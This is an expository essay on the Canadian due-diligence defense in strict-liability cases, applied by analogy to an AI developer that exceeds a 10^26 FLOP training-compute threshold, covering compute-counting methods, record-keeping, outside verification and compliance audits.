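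The care must relate to the offense charged. In *R. v. Boyd*, a crab fisher carelessly set his traps close to a closed area on May 2, 2009, and they drifted into it. The next day he contacted the fisheries department, and the trial judge acquitted him partly for being forthright. An appeal court overturned the acquittal, because contacting the department on May 3 could not show that he had been careful on May 2.

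The engineering firm Gemtec planned the closure of a landfill in Moncton, New Brunswick, and argued that it had been diligent given what the province required. But its plan let polluted runoff flow into a river, which the federal Fisheries Act prohibited. The court convicted the firm and its president because they had done nothing to keep the runoff out of the river.

In *R. v. Bata Industries* (1992), the leading case on directors, liquid waste stored at a shoe manufacturer's Ontario plant leaked into the ground. The company could not prove it had a proper system, and the court convicted it. Ontario had also charged three directors with failing to take all reasonable care. According to Keen and colleagues, the judge considered whether the board had set up a system with supervision and inspection, and whether officers had instructions to report to the board regularly and to report serious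 violations promptly. Directors could reasonably rely on those reports, but they had to review them, know the standards of their own industry and others with similar risks, and "immediately and personally react" on learning that the system had failed. The judge acquitted the chairman, Thomas Bata, who was remote from the plant, and convicted the two directors who were closer to it.

### The factors

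How much care is reasonable depends on the circumstances. In *R. v. Gonder* (1981), a Yukon court listed five factors: the gravity of the potential harm, its likelihood, the alternatives available, the knowledge or skill expected of the defendant, and how far the causes were beyond the defendant's control. An Ontario court listed fourteen in *R. v. Commander Business Furniture* (1992), including foreseeability, industry standards, cost, complexity and how promptly the defendant responded. Courts still use both lists but don't treat them as complete.

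Courts require more care when the work is more dangerous. Workers at an Ontario propane facility illegally transferred propane from one truck to another, causing explosions that killed a worker and forced about 12,000 people to leave their homes. OHS Insider's *ECI's 8th Annual Due Diligence Scorecard* reports that the court convicted the companies and called the standard for training and supervision in that business "extremely high and strict".

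Courts also expect more of experts. In *R. v. Gould*, an experienced lobster fisher measured his catch with a gauge that nobody had checked against the fisheries department's gauge. Some of the lobsters were too small, and the court rejected his defense.

Only the Ontario list includes cost, although cost presumably affects which alternatives are reasonable. In the cases described here, cost mostly counts against defendants who skipped a simple precaution or cut back on one they already had.

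Following industry practice helps a defendant but is not enough if the defendant knows the practice doesn't work. A Newfoundland fisherman named Rideout had a license to catch whelks, a kind of sea snail, longer than 63 millimeters. Measuring each one was impractical, so he sorted them on a grading table, as other fishermen did. He knew the table let undersized whelks through, and the court convicted him because it was his job to find a system that worked. Otherwise, an industry could lower the legal standard if its members were all careless in the same way.

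A company that takes less care than its industry peers has a weaker defense. In *R. v. Syncrude Canada* (2010), about 1,600 birds died after landing on a pond of oil sands waste in Alberta in April 2008, when a thick mat of bitumen covered much of the surface. Syncrude normally used sound cannons and human effigies to keep birds away, and the court accepted that these could work. But the company had cut the number of devices and the staff who ran them, had started later in the season than its peers, and had not put cannons around the pond before the birds arrived.

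Syncrude blamed record snowfall for the delay. The judge found such snow "rare but not completely unprecedented" and thought a reasonable company would have done more. But he did not require the best possible system. An expert had recommended having the devices ready in early spring and training the staff formally, and the judge said operators would be wise to follow this advice but could prove reasonable care without doing so.

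### Which event the defendant should have foreseen

Almost any accident is foreseeable if a court describes it broadly enough. Everyone who stores fuel knows it can leak, but hardly anyone could predict exactly how a particular leak will happen. Two British Columbia Court of Appeal decisions show how much the description matters.

In *R. v. Imperial Oil* (2000), waste water from a refinery failed a toxicity test because it contained a gasoline additive. The company had tested its waste water more often than its permit required. The supplier's safety sheet did not warn that the additive could harm fish, and no published research suggested it was hazardous. The majority still upheld a conviction, reasoning that a large company with access to experts should have discovered the danger, especially since testing for toxicity was simple. Justice Newbury dissented and accused her colleagues of applying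 "a standard of perfection".

Two years later, in *R. v. MacMillan Bloedel*, the same court acquitted a company whose underground pipes had leaked fuel into water used by fish. Microbes had corroded the pipes in a way the company could not have predicted. The court held that the defense depended on whether the company should have foreseen the prohibited act itself. The foreseeability of contamination in general did not defeat the defense, and the company did not have to show that the specific cause was unforeseeable. This last point is hard to apply, because the court then treated the unforeseeable cause as decisive. It seems to have reasoned that the company reasonably believed its pipes were sound, and would have been right without the microbes.

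MacMillan Bloedel could explain its leak, but in *R. v. Petro-Canada* (2003), nobody could establish why a pipe had failed and spilled gasoline. The trial judge convicted the company because he thought he could not assess its care without knowing the cause. A second judge acquitted it, holding that the defense should succeed unless the company had plainly been careless or had broken industry standards or statutory commitments. The Ontario Court of Appeal rejected both approaches and ordered a new trial. It held that the company did not have to prove the cause, but that the second judge's rule would have put too much of the burden on the prosecution.

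Mondaq's *Courts Give Further Direction on Due Diligence* explains that a defendant that knows the cause of a failure can limit its evidence to the precautions it took against that cause, but one that doesn't must show that it took reasonable care against every foreseeable cause. If Petro-Canada could have proved that a bad weld broke its pipe, it might have needed to show only how it checked its welds. Without that proof, it also had to show reasonable care against corrosion, excess pressure and anything else that might foreseeably break a pipe. An AI developer that never found out why its compute meter failed would likewise have to show reasonable care against every foreseeable cause.

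A defendant that cannot explain what caused an accident can still prove due diligence, but it is difficult. Siskinds describes a company called UBA that could not explain why a disc had failed and caused a spill. The courts accepted that UBA had been diligent, though they also dismissed the charge because the spill had no harmful effect.

The due-diligence defense succeeded in *R. v. MV Marathassa* (2019), a case about a cargo ship that leaked fuel oil into English Bay, off Vancouver. The leak came from two construction defects. Badly installed alarm sensors had left small holes in a fuel tank, and debris had kept a valve from closing fully. The defects were not visible, and the crew had tested the alarms regularly. Well-regarded Japanese shipbuilders had built the ship under outside inspection. The judge accepted both forms of the defense, finding that it was reasonable to believe the ship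 was sound and that its operators had taken reasonable care to prevent pollution.

### A death in Sudbury

On September 30, 2015, a road grader reversing through an intersection in downtown Sudbury, Ontario, struck and killed a pedestrian, Cécile Paquette. The driver worked for Interpaving, a contractor the city had hired to repair a water main. Ontario's rules required a fence at least 1.8 meters high between the work and the public, and signallers to guide the driver, but the site had neither. Interpaving pleaded guilty.

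Ontario also charged the city under its workplace safety statute, which requires an employer to ensure that workers and contractors carry out the prescribed safety measures. An employer has a defense if it proves that it took "every precaution reasonable in the circumstances". In 2018 the trial judge acquitted the city because she thought it did not control the work and so was not an employer. She added that it had been diligent anyway. The first appeal judge agreed about control and did not discuss diligence. In 2021 the Ontario Court of Appeal held that the city was an employer because it had sent its own quality inspectors to the site. The court returned the question of diligence to the lower court.

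The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Greater Sudbury (City)* (2023) upheld that result only because the judges split 4–4, and a tie leaves the lower court's order in place. Justice Martin, writing for four judges, held that the prosecution did not have to prove that the city controlled the site, but that a defendant could raise its lack of control as part of the due-diligence defense. She reasoned that an employer knows best what it controls, and that if prosecutors had to prove control, every company on a site would say another company had it.

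Justices Rowe and O'Bonsawin, joined by Justice Karakatsanis, would have applied a safety rule to an employer only if it related to work the employer controlled. They warned that otherwise "everyone who employs anyone is responsible for everything that anyone does". They doubted that punishing a company with no control makes anyone safer. Justice Côté would have restored the acquittals. The disagreement affects the burden of proof, because under Martin's view the defendant loses if the evidence about control is evenly balanced.

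Martin listed four considerations for deciding whether an owner that hires a contractor has been diligent:

1. how much control the owner had over the workplace or the workers
2. whether it handed control to the contractor because it lacked the necessary skill or knowledge itself
3. whether it checked, before signing the contract, that the contractor could follow the safety rules
4. whether it effectively monitored and supervised the contractor's work

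She wrote for only half the court, but Justice Cornell of the Ontario Superior Court of Justice used her list to reconsider the city's diligence in *R. v. Greater Sudbury (City)*, and on August 23, 2024, upheld the trial judge's finding that the city had been diligent. A city employee had testified that the city lacked the resources or capability to run such a project, and the city had paid Interpaving a premium for its expertise. It had used Interpaving on about 40 projects in the previous five years and required the company's workers to take safety training. During the work, the city attended progress meetings, passed on complaints, and raised concerns about fencing, signs and crosswalks. On September 15, two weeks before the death, it warned Interpaving about traffic chaos at the intersection.

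The finding on control is harder to accept. Under the contract, the city could have workers removed and suspend the project for any reason. Cornell gave these powers little weight because there was no evidence that the city had ever used them. But in *Sault Ste. Marie*, Dickson thought that a party with a right to intervene should normally be liable for failing to do so. The city knew about the traffic problem, and a stricter judge might have asked why it did not stop the work until there were signallers. However, an owner that starts giving orders on safety may become legally responsible for the whole project, as Imperial Oil did in a 1993 case. The city therefore had a reason to warn its contractor and leave the response to the contractor.

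Prosecutors asked to appeal again, arguing that the courts had relied on the city's general diligence rather than on steps directed at the violations. Justice Coroza of the Ontario Court of Appeal refused permission on March 31, 2025. According to Hicks Morley's *Ontario Court of Appeal Denies Crown Leave to Appeal* (2025), he noted that the city had specifically warned Interpaving about knocked-down fencing and inadequate signs. He also called the threshold for a further appeal "very high".

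The outcome is a weaker precedent than it looks because Cornell could overturn the trial judge's findings only for a clear and serious error. He decided only that she was entitled to find the city diligent, and another judge might have been entitled to find the opposite. These four considerations may still be useful in other cases. Levy, Jakibchuk and Barbalat suggest in *Ontario, Canada Court Affirms City Lacked Control of Workplace* that the considerations could apply to a staffing agency whose employees work under a client's supervision.

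Hiring an expert does not help much if the defendant's own staff make the dangerous decision. In 2014, the University of British Columbia hired a refrigeration company to repair the cooling system at its ice arena. The company's mechanic poured a solution containing ammonia into a storm sewer, and investigators later found about 70 dead fish in a nearby creek. The court convicted the university despite its argument that it had relied on a qualified contractor. The university's chief engineer had barred the mechanic from using an indoor drain and allowed him to use the storm sewer. The university also had not introduced its storm-drain policy at the arena, even though a chlorine leak from its swimming pool had recently killed hundreds of fish.

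### How often the defense succeeds

Defendants lose most of the contested cases. The trade publication OHS Insider has counted reported Canadian rulings on the defense since 2006. Its *Due Diligence Scorecard* covers workplace safety cases from 2007 to 2016, and its *Are you doing everything necessary to comply with the OHS laws* covers more recent ones. A smaller count covers environmental cases. The table does not count split verdicts as successes.

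| Reported rulings | Cases | Defense succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety, 2007–2016 | 161 | 29 | 18% |
| British Columbia only | 59 | 3 | 5% |
| Rest of Canada | 102 | 26 | 25% |
| Workplace safety, 2023 | 14 | 0 | 0% |
| Workplace safety, 2024 | 22 | 4 | 18% |
| Workplace safety, 2025 | 21 | 5 | 24% |
| Environment, June 2012 to September 2013 | 10 | 2 | 20% |

British Columbia lowers the average for 2007 to 2016 because a tribunal there handles these disputes, including minor fines that few companies elsewhere would contest. The figure for the rest of Canada is probably a better guide to what happens in court.

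None of these rates measures a careful company's chance of acquittal. Regulators impose hundreds of workplace safety penalties a year, and most cases settle. Prosecutors may not charge a company with a good record of diligence, and a company with no defense has good reason to plead guilty. The counts also leave out unreported decisions.

### Judging with hindsight

Keen and colleagues think defendants lose partly because judges use hindsight. After an accident, someone can nearly always think of another precaution that would have prevented it. If a court treats the missing precaution as proof of carelessness, no defendant can succeed, and strict liability becomes absolute liability in practice. They worry that companies would then have less reason to pay for prevention. All three authors are lawyers who advise businesses, and one works for Rio Tinto Alcan, whose conviction is among their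 examples.

In April 2011, Rio Tinto had to reduce the flow through its hydroelectric station so that an electricity company could make an emergency repair and avoid the risk of widespread blackouts in British Columbia. The river below the station dropped 40 centimeters in half an hour, and young salmon were stranded and died. Rio Tinto had planned the timing to protect the eggs of an endangered fish, and when it told the federal fisheries department about its plans, an official replied, "do what you have to do". The trial judge thought the company could have considered reducing the flow at night or sending people to rescue the salmon. There was evidence that working at night would have added to the risks and that a rescue took weeks to arrange, but the judge answered that Rio Tinto had made no effort at all for the salmon.

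The 2023 trial decision against Mossman, the mining executive whose appeal failed in 2026, has also drawn criticism. A laboratory had stopped testing his mine's wastewater because the company had stopped paying it, and the court accepted that he did not know. It convicted him partly because the mine lacked a "fool proof system" for monitoring. Taken literally, that is a much higher standard than reasonable care. However, Mossman had relied mainly on a technical defense, so the judge was not ruling directly on due diligence.

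Courts inevitably judge care in hindsight. In *Gonder*, the judge wrote that the best way to assess care is often "comparing what was done against what could have been done". Martin quoted this line in *Greater Sudbury* when she explained why control matters to the defense, and added that what "could have been done" covers only steps within the defendant's control. That limit also gives some protection against hindsight because it rules out impossible precautions. It does not rule out possible precautions that no reasonable person would have thought of at the time. Foreseeability has to exclude those, and it arguably failed to in *Imperial Oil*.

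OHS Insider found that in 76% of the workplace safety cases defendants lost between 2007 and 2016, the company had provided for the relevant function, such as training or supervision, but had not carried it out properly. The lack of any safety system was the decisive failing in only 11 cases. That suggests judges mostly hold companies to their own systems instead of inventing new precautions. Hindsight may still affect these rulings, since it is easy to say after an injury that the training must have been inadequate. But several of the environmental defendants had clear warnings. One British Columbia district ignored repeated advice to install a device to prevent backflow at a well, and cow effluent later got into the drinking water.

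Keen and colleagues also argue that judges are fairer to defendants who plead a mistake of fact, because the judges then consider what the defendant knew at the time. Keen and colleagues fear that companies will learn to avoid looking for risks, but the cases give that strategy little support. The city of Thunder Bay succeeded with this defense after low water below its dam killed fish, but the dam had run since 1984 without a similar report, and the city had asked the provincial ministry how much water it needed to release. Gibson Energy failed in 2019, even though a federal enforcement officer had given it the wrong figure for how much chlorine harms fish. The company knew that its chlorinated water system often leaked, and the judge held that it should have found out for itself how toxic the water was.

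## What a developer's compute records would have to show

A developer charged with unlicensed training would have to prove that it had a sound method for counting its training compute and that it checked the count. Engineers can calculate compute from the size of the model and the amount of text it processed, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the EU's AI Act, allow either method.

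### Counting from the model

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token in training, the software runs the model forwards to make a prediction, then works backwards to calculate how to adjust each parameter, or weight. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. Training therefore takes roughly six operations per parameter per token.

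The example firm's model has 10^12 parameters, or a trillion, and the firm pretrained it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 operations x 10^12 parameters x 1.5 x 10^13 tokens = 9.0 x 10^25 FLOP

In reinforcement learning, the model only needs a forward pass to generate a token, so generation takes two operations per parameter. The firm's model wrote 4.5 trillion tokens of attempts:

2 operations x 10^12 parameters x 4.5 x 10^12 tokens = 0.9 x 10^25 FLOP

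The firm then trained on one trillion of those tokens and threw the rest away:

6 operations x 10^12 parameters x 1.0 x 10^12 tokens = 0.6 x 10^25 FLOP

The total is 1.05 x 10^26. If the firm had counted only the compute used to generate the tokens it kept, generation would have come to 0.2 x 10^25 and the total to 9.8 x 10^25, which is under the threshold. So a firm that counts generation can still wrongly conclude that it is under the threshold if it leaves out the discarded attempts.

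The formula approximates the compute for "dense" models, in which every token passes through every parameter. Many large models send each token through only some of their parameters, so an engineer who counted all of them would overstate the compute, perhaps several times over. The formula also leaves out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text and may matter when a model writes very long attempts. *Training compute thresholds*, a report in a collection of studies for the EU, discusses the difficulty of estimating compute for complex architectures and the need for standard methods.

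### Counting from the chips

For the hardware count, engineers multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, their running time and their utilization, which is the share of peak speed they actually reached. The example firm pretrained its model on 30,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

30,000 chips x 10^15 operations per second x 40% x 7,776,000 seconds = 9.3 x 10^25 FLOP

This is within 4% of the count from the model, but the agreement depends heavily on the utilization figure. If the chips had averaged 45%, the hardware count would be 1.05 x 10^26, and the firm would have crossed the threshold before reinforcement learning began. A firm this close to the threshold can't rely on the hardware count alone.

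### What belongs in the total

Neither method settles which work to include, so the statute or the regulator must specify it. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes the AI Act as the most concrete threshold regime in force. The Act does not require a license, but it presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has the capabilities that bring extra duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts. A developer charged under the model offense could still cite them as evidence of what its industry considers a proper count.

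The general rule in the European Commission's guidelines (2025) is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer trains on synthetic data (text that a model has generated) that is not public, it must also count the compute used to generate that data, including any it discarded. For example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. By this standard, the example firm's total is almost certainly 1.05 x 10^26.

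In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) favor a broader count of compute in most respects, because developers could otherwise shift work into uncounted categories. They would exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, so that developers have no reason to do less of it.

| Work | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
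| Generating private synthetic data | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning only to make a model refuse criminal requests | Counted | Not counted |
| Testing a model for dangerous abilities | Not counted | Not counted |
| Training a "teacher" model whose outputs train another model | Not counted | Counted |
| Repeating operations to save memory | Not counted | Counted |
| Abandoned branches of the main training run | No express rule | Counted |

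Some of these choices could decide a prosecution. To save memory, engineers often have the chips repeat part of the forward pass instead of storing its results. Repeating all of it would raise the count from six operations per parameter to eight, and the example firm's pretraining total from 9.0 x 10^25 operations to 1.2 x 10^26. The guidelines exclude these repeated operations, but a statute that refers only to the operations used in training might include them, since the chips did perform them.

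The guidelines also exclude failed experiments that contributed only lessons for the engineers. They don't expressly cover a main run that fails and restarts. Suppose a fault corrupts the example firm's model on day 60 of pretraining, and the engineers go back to a copy they saved on day 55, losing five days of work, or about 0.5 x 10^25 FLOP. A developer could argue that the lost work contributed nothing to the finished model and should be left out. If it counts, even a firm whose other training really came to 9.6 x 10^25 FLOP would total 1.01 x 10^26.

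Teacher models are a more serious gap. According to Casper and colleagues, a draft of the guidelines counted the compute used to train them, but the final text does not. A firm could train a teacher with 9 x 10^25 FLOP and use its outputs to train a second model with 5 x 10^25. Neither model would reach 10^26 FLOP, though together they would use 1.4 x 10^26. The firm would only have to add to its count for the second model the compute the teacher used to generate that model's private training data. This looks more like a problem for the drafters than for a court deciding whether a developer was careful, since a firm that follows the published rule has done nothing unlawful.

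Fine-tuning by the original developer always counts under the guidelines, because they treat everything the developer does to a model after pretraining begins as part of that model's lifecycle. Another company takes on the duties of a model's provider only if it modifies the model with more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A firm that took another developer's model just over 10^26 with a little fine-tuning would have used far less than a third, but it could still be guilty under a statute that counts the original training.

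A developer may have to satisfy several of these rules at once. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining frontier model* that New York has the same threshold as California, ten times the EU's. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposed international agreements, one of which would set a separate limit of 10^23 on training after pretraining. The example firm's reinforcement learning used 150 times that much compute. It would be sensible for the firm to record the compute for each kind of work separately, so that it can add up the total under any of these rules without reconstructing it later.

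### How far below the threshold to plan

The guidelines let developers use any estimation method that, in their best judgment, is accurate to within 30%, but developers must document their assumptions and the remaining uncertainty. The true figure could then be up to 1.3 times the estimate. To be confident of staying under 10^26, a firm with a 30% margin of error would have to plan for less than 10^26 / 1.3, or about 7.7 x 10^25. That limit would rise to about 9.1 x 10^25 with a 10% margin and 9.5 x 10^25 with a 5% margin.

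The example firm's managers expected 9.6 x 10^25, and the true total was about 9% higher. That error is well within the Commission's margin, but it made the training an offense. The Commission's margin suits a duty to report, where the regulator needs only a rough figure. A firm would be misusing that margin if it relied on it to justify planning a run at 96% of a criminal threshold.

Courts are unlikely to require every developer to stop at 7.7 x 10^25, giving up almost a quarter of the compute the law allows. The reasonable margin depends on how accurately the firm can measure its compute, and it should shrink during the run as records replace estimates. If the firm could show after pretraining that its count of 9.0 x 10^25 was accurate to within 3%, it might have used as much as 9.27 x 10^25, leaving 0.73 x 10^25 below the limit. With a 30% margin on the remaining work, it could plan for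 another 0.56 x 10^25. The managers planned for 0.6 x 10^25, so their margin was too small even if their meter had worked.

### The records themselves

No court has ruled on what compute records a developer must keep. Canadian courts look for a proper system, and for a compute threshold that system would probably need at least seven things.

The records would have to include a forecast made before the run. The European Commission expects developers to estimate the total before the main pretraining run starts, because they have to allocate chips in advance anyway. They must notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate is over the threshold, and should keep monitoring if it is under. A single figure of 9.6 x 10^25 would not help the example firm much, since nobody could tell from it that the firm had left out generation. Casper and colleagues propose an itemized report that gives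 each activity's purpose, the calculation, and the reasons for any estimate or exemption. A separate line for generation would have required the firm to enter a number or explain why there was none.

The records would have to show **a running total of compute for each model lineage**, meaning a base model and everything the developer makes from it. If the pretraining and reinforcement learning teams kept separate accounts, one would show 9.0 x 10^25 and the other 1.5 x 10^25, and neither team would see a problem, even though the total is 1.05 x 10^26. The same can happen when models are merged. Two teams might each add 0.7 x 10^25 to a copy of the base model, bringing each copy to 9.7 x 10^25. If the firm then averages the two sets of weights into one model, the total is 1.04 x 10^26, because under the guidelines it includes the training behind all the weights that go into a merged model.

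The records would have to cover every cluster and cloud provider the developer uses. Developers can generate training text on different chips from the ones that update the model, and may rent those chips from another company. A meter on the main cluster would miss that generation even if the software worked perfectly. The firm would need a list of every place it runs jobs, which it could check against its invoices, and would need to label each job by purpose. *Beyond Training* points out that existing thresholds attach no duties to inference, the computing a model does when it answers questions, so an engineer who labels generation for training as "inference" removes it from the count.

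**Reconciling the two counts** is the check most likely to have saved the example firm. Chips usually run well below peak speed when they generate text, because they spend much of their time fetching the model's parameters from memory. If they ran at 10% of peak, generation would have kept all 30,000 chips busy for about 35 days, while the updates, at 40%, would have taken about 6. The faulty meter would have accounted for only about 6 of the more than 40 days on the bill. The uncounted generation was less than a tenth of the total compute, but it would have been most of the chip time after pretraining.

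Reconciling the two counts only works if they are independent. Engineers often calculate utilization by dividing the count from the model by what the chips could have done at peak speed. If they then use that utilization figure in the hardware formula, the two counts will agree even if the count from the model is wrong. The firm would also need a separate utilization figure for each kind of work. Assuming 40% utilization throughout would put those 40 days of reinforcement learning at about 4.2 x 10^25 FLOP, when the true figure was 1.5 x 10^25.

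An alert must be set far enough below the threshold to allow for errors in the meter that triggers it. Assume again that generation and updates proceed in step. As the example firm's meter rose from 9.0 x 10^25 to 9.6 x 10^25, the true total rose from 9.0 x 10^25 to 1.05 x 10^26, passing the 10^26 threshold when the meter read 9.4 x 10^25. An alert at a reading of 9.5 x 10^25 would have come too late. An alert at 9.2 x 10^25 would have come when the true total was 9.5 x 10^25, leaving the firm time to stop and check.

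**Tamper-evident logs.** A court will want to know that nobody rewrote the records after the investigation began. A common safeguard is to give each log entry a short code calculated from the entry before it. Anyone who alters an old entry then has to recalculate every later code, and the firm can make even that detectable by regularly depositing the latest code with an outsider. This would protect the example firm from an accusation that it invented the 9.6 x 10^25 figure afterwards. It would not show that the figure was right, since a faulty meter can record wrong numbers in a secure log.

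The firm's records should name the person who received each alert and show what that person checked and why the run continued or stopped. The judge in *Bata Industries* expected directors to react at once when they learned that a system had failed. An alert sent to a shared mailbox, or to an engineer with no authority to pause a costly run, leaves evidence that the firm was warned and ignored the warning.

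### What outsiders could check

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save snapshots of a model's weights, so that inspectors could compare them with the developer's account of the training. In 2024 Heim and Koessler listed checks by outsiders as one advantage of compute thresholds. Regulators still have no such system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the regimes it examines, including the AI Act and the Biden administration's executive order, relied on developers' self-reported figures. None had an independent technical way to verify those figures or to detect undisclosed training runs.

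Outsiders could most easily check which chips a developer bought or rented. Chip suppliers know what they sold, and a cloud provider can confirm how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Their records would have shown the example firm's extra weeks of computing, but not what the chips were doing. To find that out, inspectors would need the firm's own job logs, which they could test by rerunning short sections of the training and comparing the results.

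Researchers have also proposed compute accounting, a way for a developer to prove that it did not carry out a large hidden run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could verify all its workloads without revealing their contents, and show that they add up to the full capacity of its data centers. At 40% utilization, the example firm's 30,000 chips could perform about 3.8 x 10^26 operations in a year. The firm would have to account for at least 2.8 x 10^26 of them, or about three-quarters, before an inspector could rule out another run above the threshold on the same chips.

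Compute accounting is much less useful for catching small overruns. The example firm exceeded the threshold by 0.5 x 10^25 FLOP, about 1.3% of that yearly figure, and the method is not nearly that precise. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates its feasibility as medium and lists repeated operations as one difficulty. A developer might declare a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips had performed 1.5 x 10^25.

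It also depends on knowing where all the chips are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using inspections, suppliers' records, and satellite or aerial images to find undeclared clusters. Inspections become harder if a developer spreads its training over many small sites, but whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still reveal the training. These methods are more useful for catching a firm that hides a run than for judging one that miscounted. They could also help an honest firm, because a court has more reason to trust a log if outsiders can confirm that it covers all the firm's chips.

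Estimates based on the finished model are a poor substitute for records. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimated how much compute the company used to train its Claude models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. Developers usually keep these numbers secret for competitive reasons. A prosecutor therefore could not safely infer from a model's abilities that its developer had crossed the threshold, and would need logs from the developer or the companies that supplied its chips.

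## What internal audits and compliance programs would have to show

A developer could keep excellent compute records and still lose the due-diligence defense if nobody checked them or acted on them. It would show that people did so mainly through its compliance program, meaning the rules, staff, controls, employee training and checks it uses to try to stay within the law. No court has ruled on such a program for training compute, so the cases and guidance below apply to AI only by inference.

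The developer would have to prove that its compliance program was running before the offense, dealt specifically with unlicensed training, had authority over the research teams, and worked. A written policy would not be enough, because it proves only what the company told its staff to do, and the court has to decide what the company did.

### A program that a jury rejected

In 2013 Stephen Banks, the managing director of Skansen Interiors, a London office-refurbishment company, bribed a project manager to win contracts worth £6 million. Simmons & Simmons' *First contested UK prosecution for failing to prevent bribery leads to conviction* (2018) describes two payments totaling about £10,000 and an attempt to pay another £29,000. A new chief executive discovered the bribes in early 2014 and, according to Travers Smith's *Bribery Update*, immediately started an internal investigation, adopted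 an anti-bribery policy, dismissed the managing director and reported what had happened.

Prosecutors still charged the company with failing to prevent bribery, and in *R. v. Skansen Interiors* (2018) the jury convicted it despite its argument that its procedures had been adequate. Mondaq reports that Skansen presented itself at trial as a small, local business in an open-plan office, presumably to suggest that it needed few formal controls. CMS's *The jury is out on compliance* lists some of its other evidence: the contracts prohibited bribery, emails showed that Banks knew the rules, and the company had stopped the largest payment before it went out.

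Juries in England do not give reasons, so the verdict is a limited precedent. Ashurst's *Section 7 failure to prevent bribery offence* still treats the case as a sign of the "high bar" companies face. The facts suggest some likely weaknesses in Skansen's defense. The company adopted its anti-bribery policy after the bribes. The contract clauses prohibited Banks's conduct but did not prevent it, and as managing director he was well placed to get around controls run by his own staff. The blocked payment was the company's best point, but £10,000 had already been paid by then.

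An AI developer could have the same problems. If the head of training can waive the compute limit, the limit does not constrain the person most likely to want a bigger run. A firm that halts training at 1.05 x 10^26 FLOP has shown that it can stop a run, but it has already exceeded a limit of 10^26 FLOP by 5%.

### What British and American officials look for

The British Home Office's November 2024 guidance on preventing fraud is more informative than the verdict. It has six principles: commitment from senior management, risk assessment, proportionate procedures, due diligence on the people who act for the company, communication and training, and monitoring and review. Browne Jacobson's *Navigating the new 'failure to prevent fraud' offence* (2024) explains that a company's procedures count only if they were in place when the fraud happened.

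Lewis Silkin (2024) suggests that companies may find it easiest to extend the risk assessments they already have for bribery and other economic crime. An AI developer might similarly extend its safety framework, but it would have to add rules for counting the compute used to generate text toward the compute threshold, which a framework about bioweapons and cyberattacks does not cover. A compliance program that omits the threshold is poor evidence that the developer took care to stay below it.

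A risk assessment for this offense would list the ways a model could cross the threshold without anyone deciding it should, such as through uncounted compute used for generation, merging models, or work done on rented chips or by contractors. Under the Home Office guidance, a company may decide not to guard against a risk, but it should record the decision and who made it.

The rigor expected of a compliance program should also depend on how close the developer comes to the compute limit. A developer whose largest model took 10^24 FLOP could reasonably rely on a rough yearly estimate of its training compute, but one planning to use 96% of the permitted amount could not.

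U.S. federal prosecutors use the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) when they decide whether to charge a company and what penalty to seek. They ask whether the company's compliance program is well designed, has enough resources and power to function, and works in practice. A good program is not a defense in federal court, but these questions are a useful guide to what a court elsewhere might want to see.

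On resources and power, they compare the compliance staff's technology with the rest of the business's, and ask whether compliance staff have ever stopped or changed a deal. An AI developer would look bad if its researchers could watch 30,000 chips on a live dashboard while its compliance officer received a monthly spreadsheet. The best evidence of authority would be a record of the compliance officer pausing a training run over the research team's objections. A careful firm may never have needed to pause one. It would then have to show who could have done so and that the procedure worked in a drill.

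The 2020 edition of the U.S. Department of Justice's guidance on corporate compliance programs tells prosecutors to consider whether managers enforce the program or quietly push employees to ignore it. If engineers lose a bonus when a launch is late, few of them will ask for two weeks to recount the compute used in training.

Prosecutors assess a compliance program both as it stood at the time of the offense and as it stands when they decide on charges, according to a summary on JD Supra. Only the program's state at the time of the offense bears on a due-diligence defense, though later improvements might reduce the sentence.

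### Who checks the controls

Internal audit is a unit that tests whether a company's controls work and reports to the board or a board committee. It should not operate the controls it tests. At the example firm, a compute team would run the meter, keep the ledger and respond to alerts. If the same team also audited the meter, the engineer who had left out generation might also decide whether the meter was complete. The auditors would need someone who can read job logs, and they should not report to the head of training.

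An outside auditor has less reason to protect the company than an internal one, but it knows the systems less well and often sees only what the company chooses to show it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that outside evaluators should not own equity in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. That is a sensible test for a compute auditor too.

The annual audit of a company's accounts is not a substitute for a compliance program. The Fraud Advisory Panel notes that under the Home Office guidance, this compulsory audit is not enough to establish the fraud defense, although audits can help. A financial auditor might confirm that the example firm owed its cloud provider for 40 days of computing without asking what the chips were used for.

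### Tests that would find the missing compute

Auditors can check whether the compute ledger correctly records a sample of jobs. They should draw the sample from the software that assigns jobs to chips, or from the cloud provider's bill, because a sample drawn from the ledger would not include any job the ledger left out.

Random sampling finds common errors quickly. If the firm ran 10,000 jobs and 2,000 were missing from the ledger, a random sample of 20 jobs would include at least one unrecorded job about 99% of the time. But if only ten very large jobs were missing, the auditors would have to check about 2,600 jobs to have a 95% chance of finding one.

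They can do much better by sampling chip-hours instead of jobs, which makes larger jobs more likely to be selected. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. If those ten jobs took up 5% of all chip-hours, a sample of 60 chip-hours would give the same 95% chance. Financial auditors use a similar method to select invoices by value.

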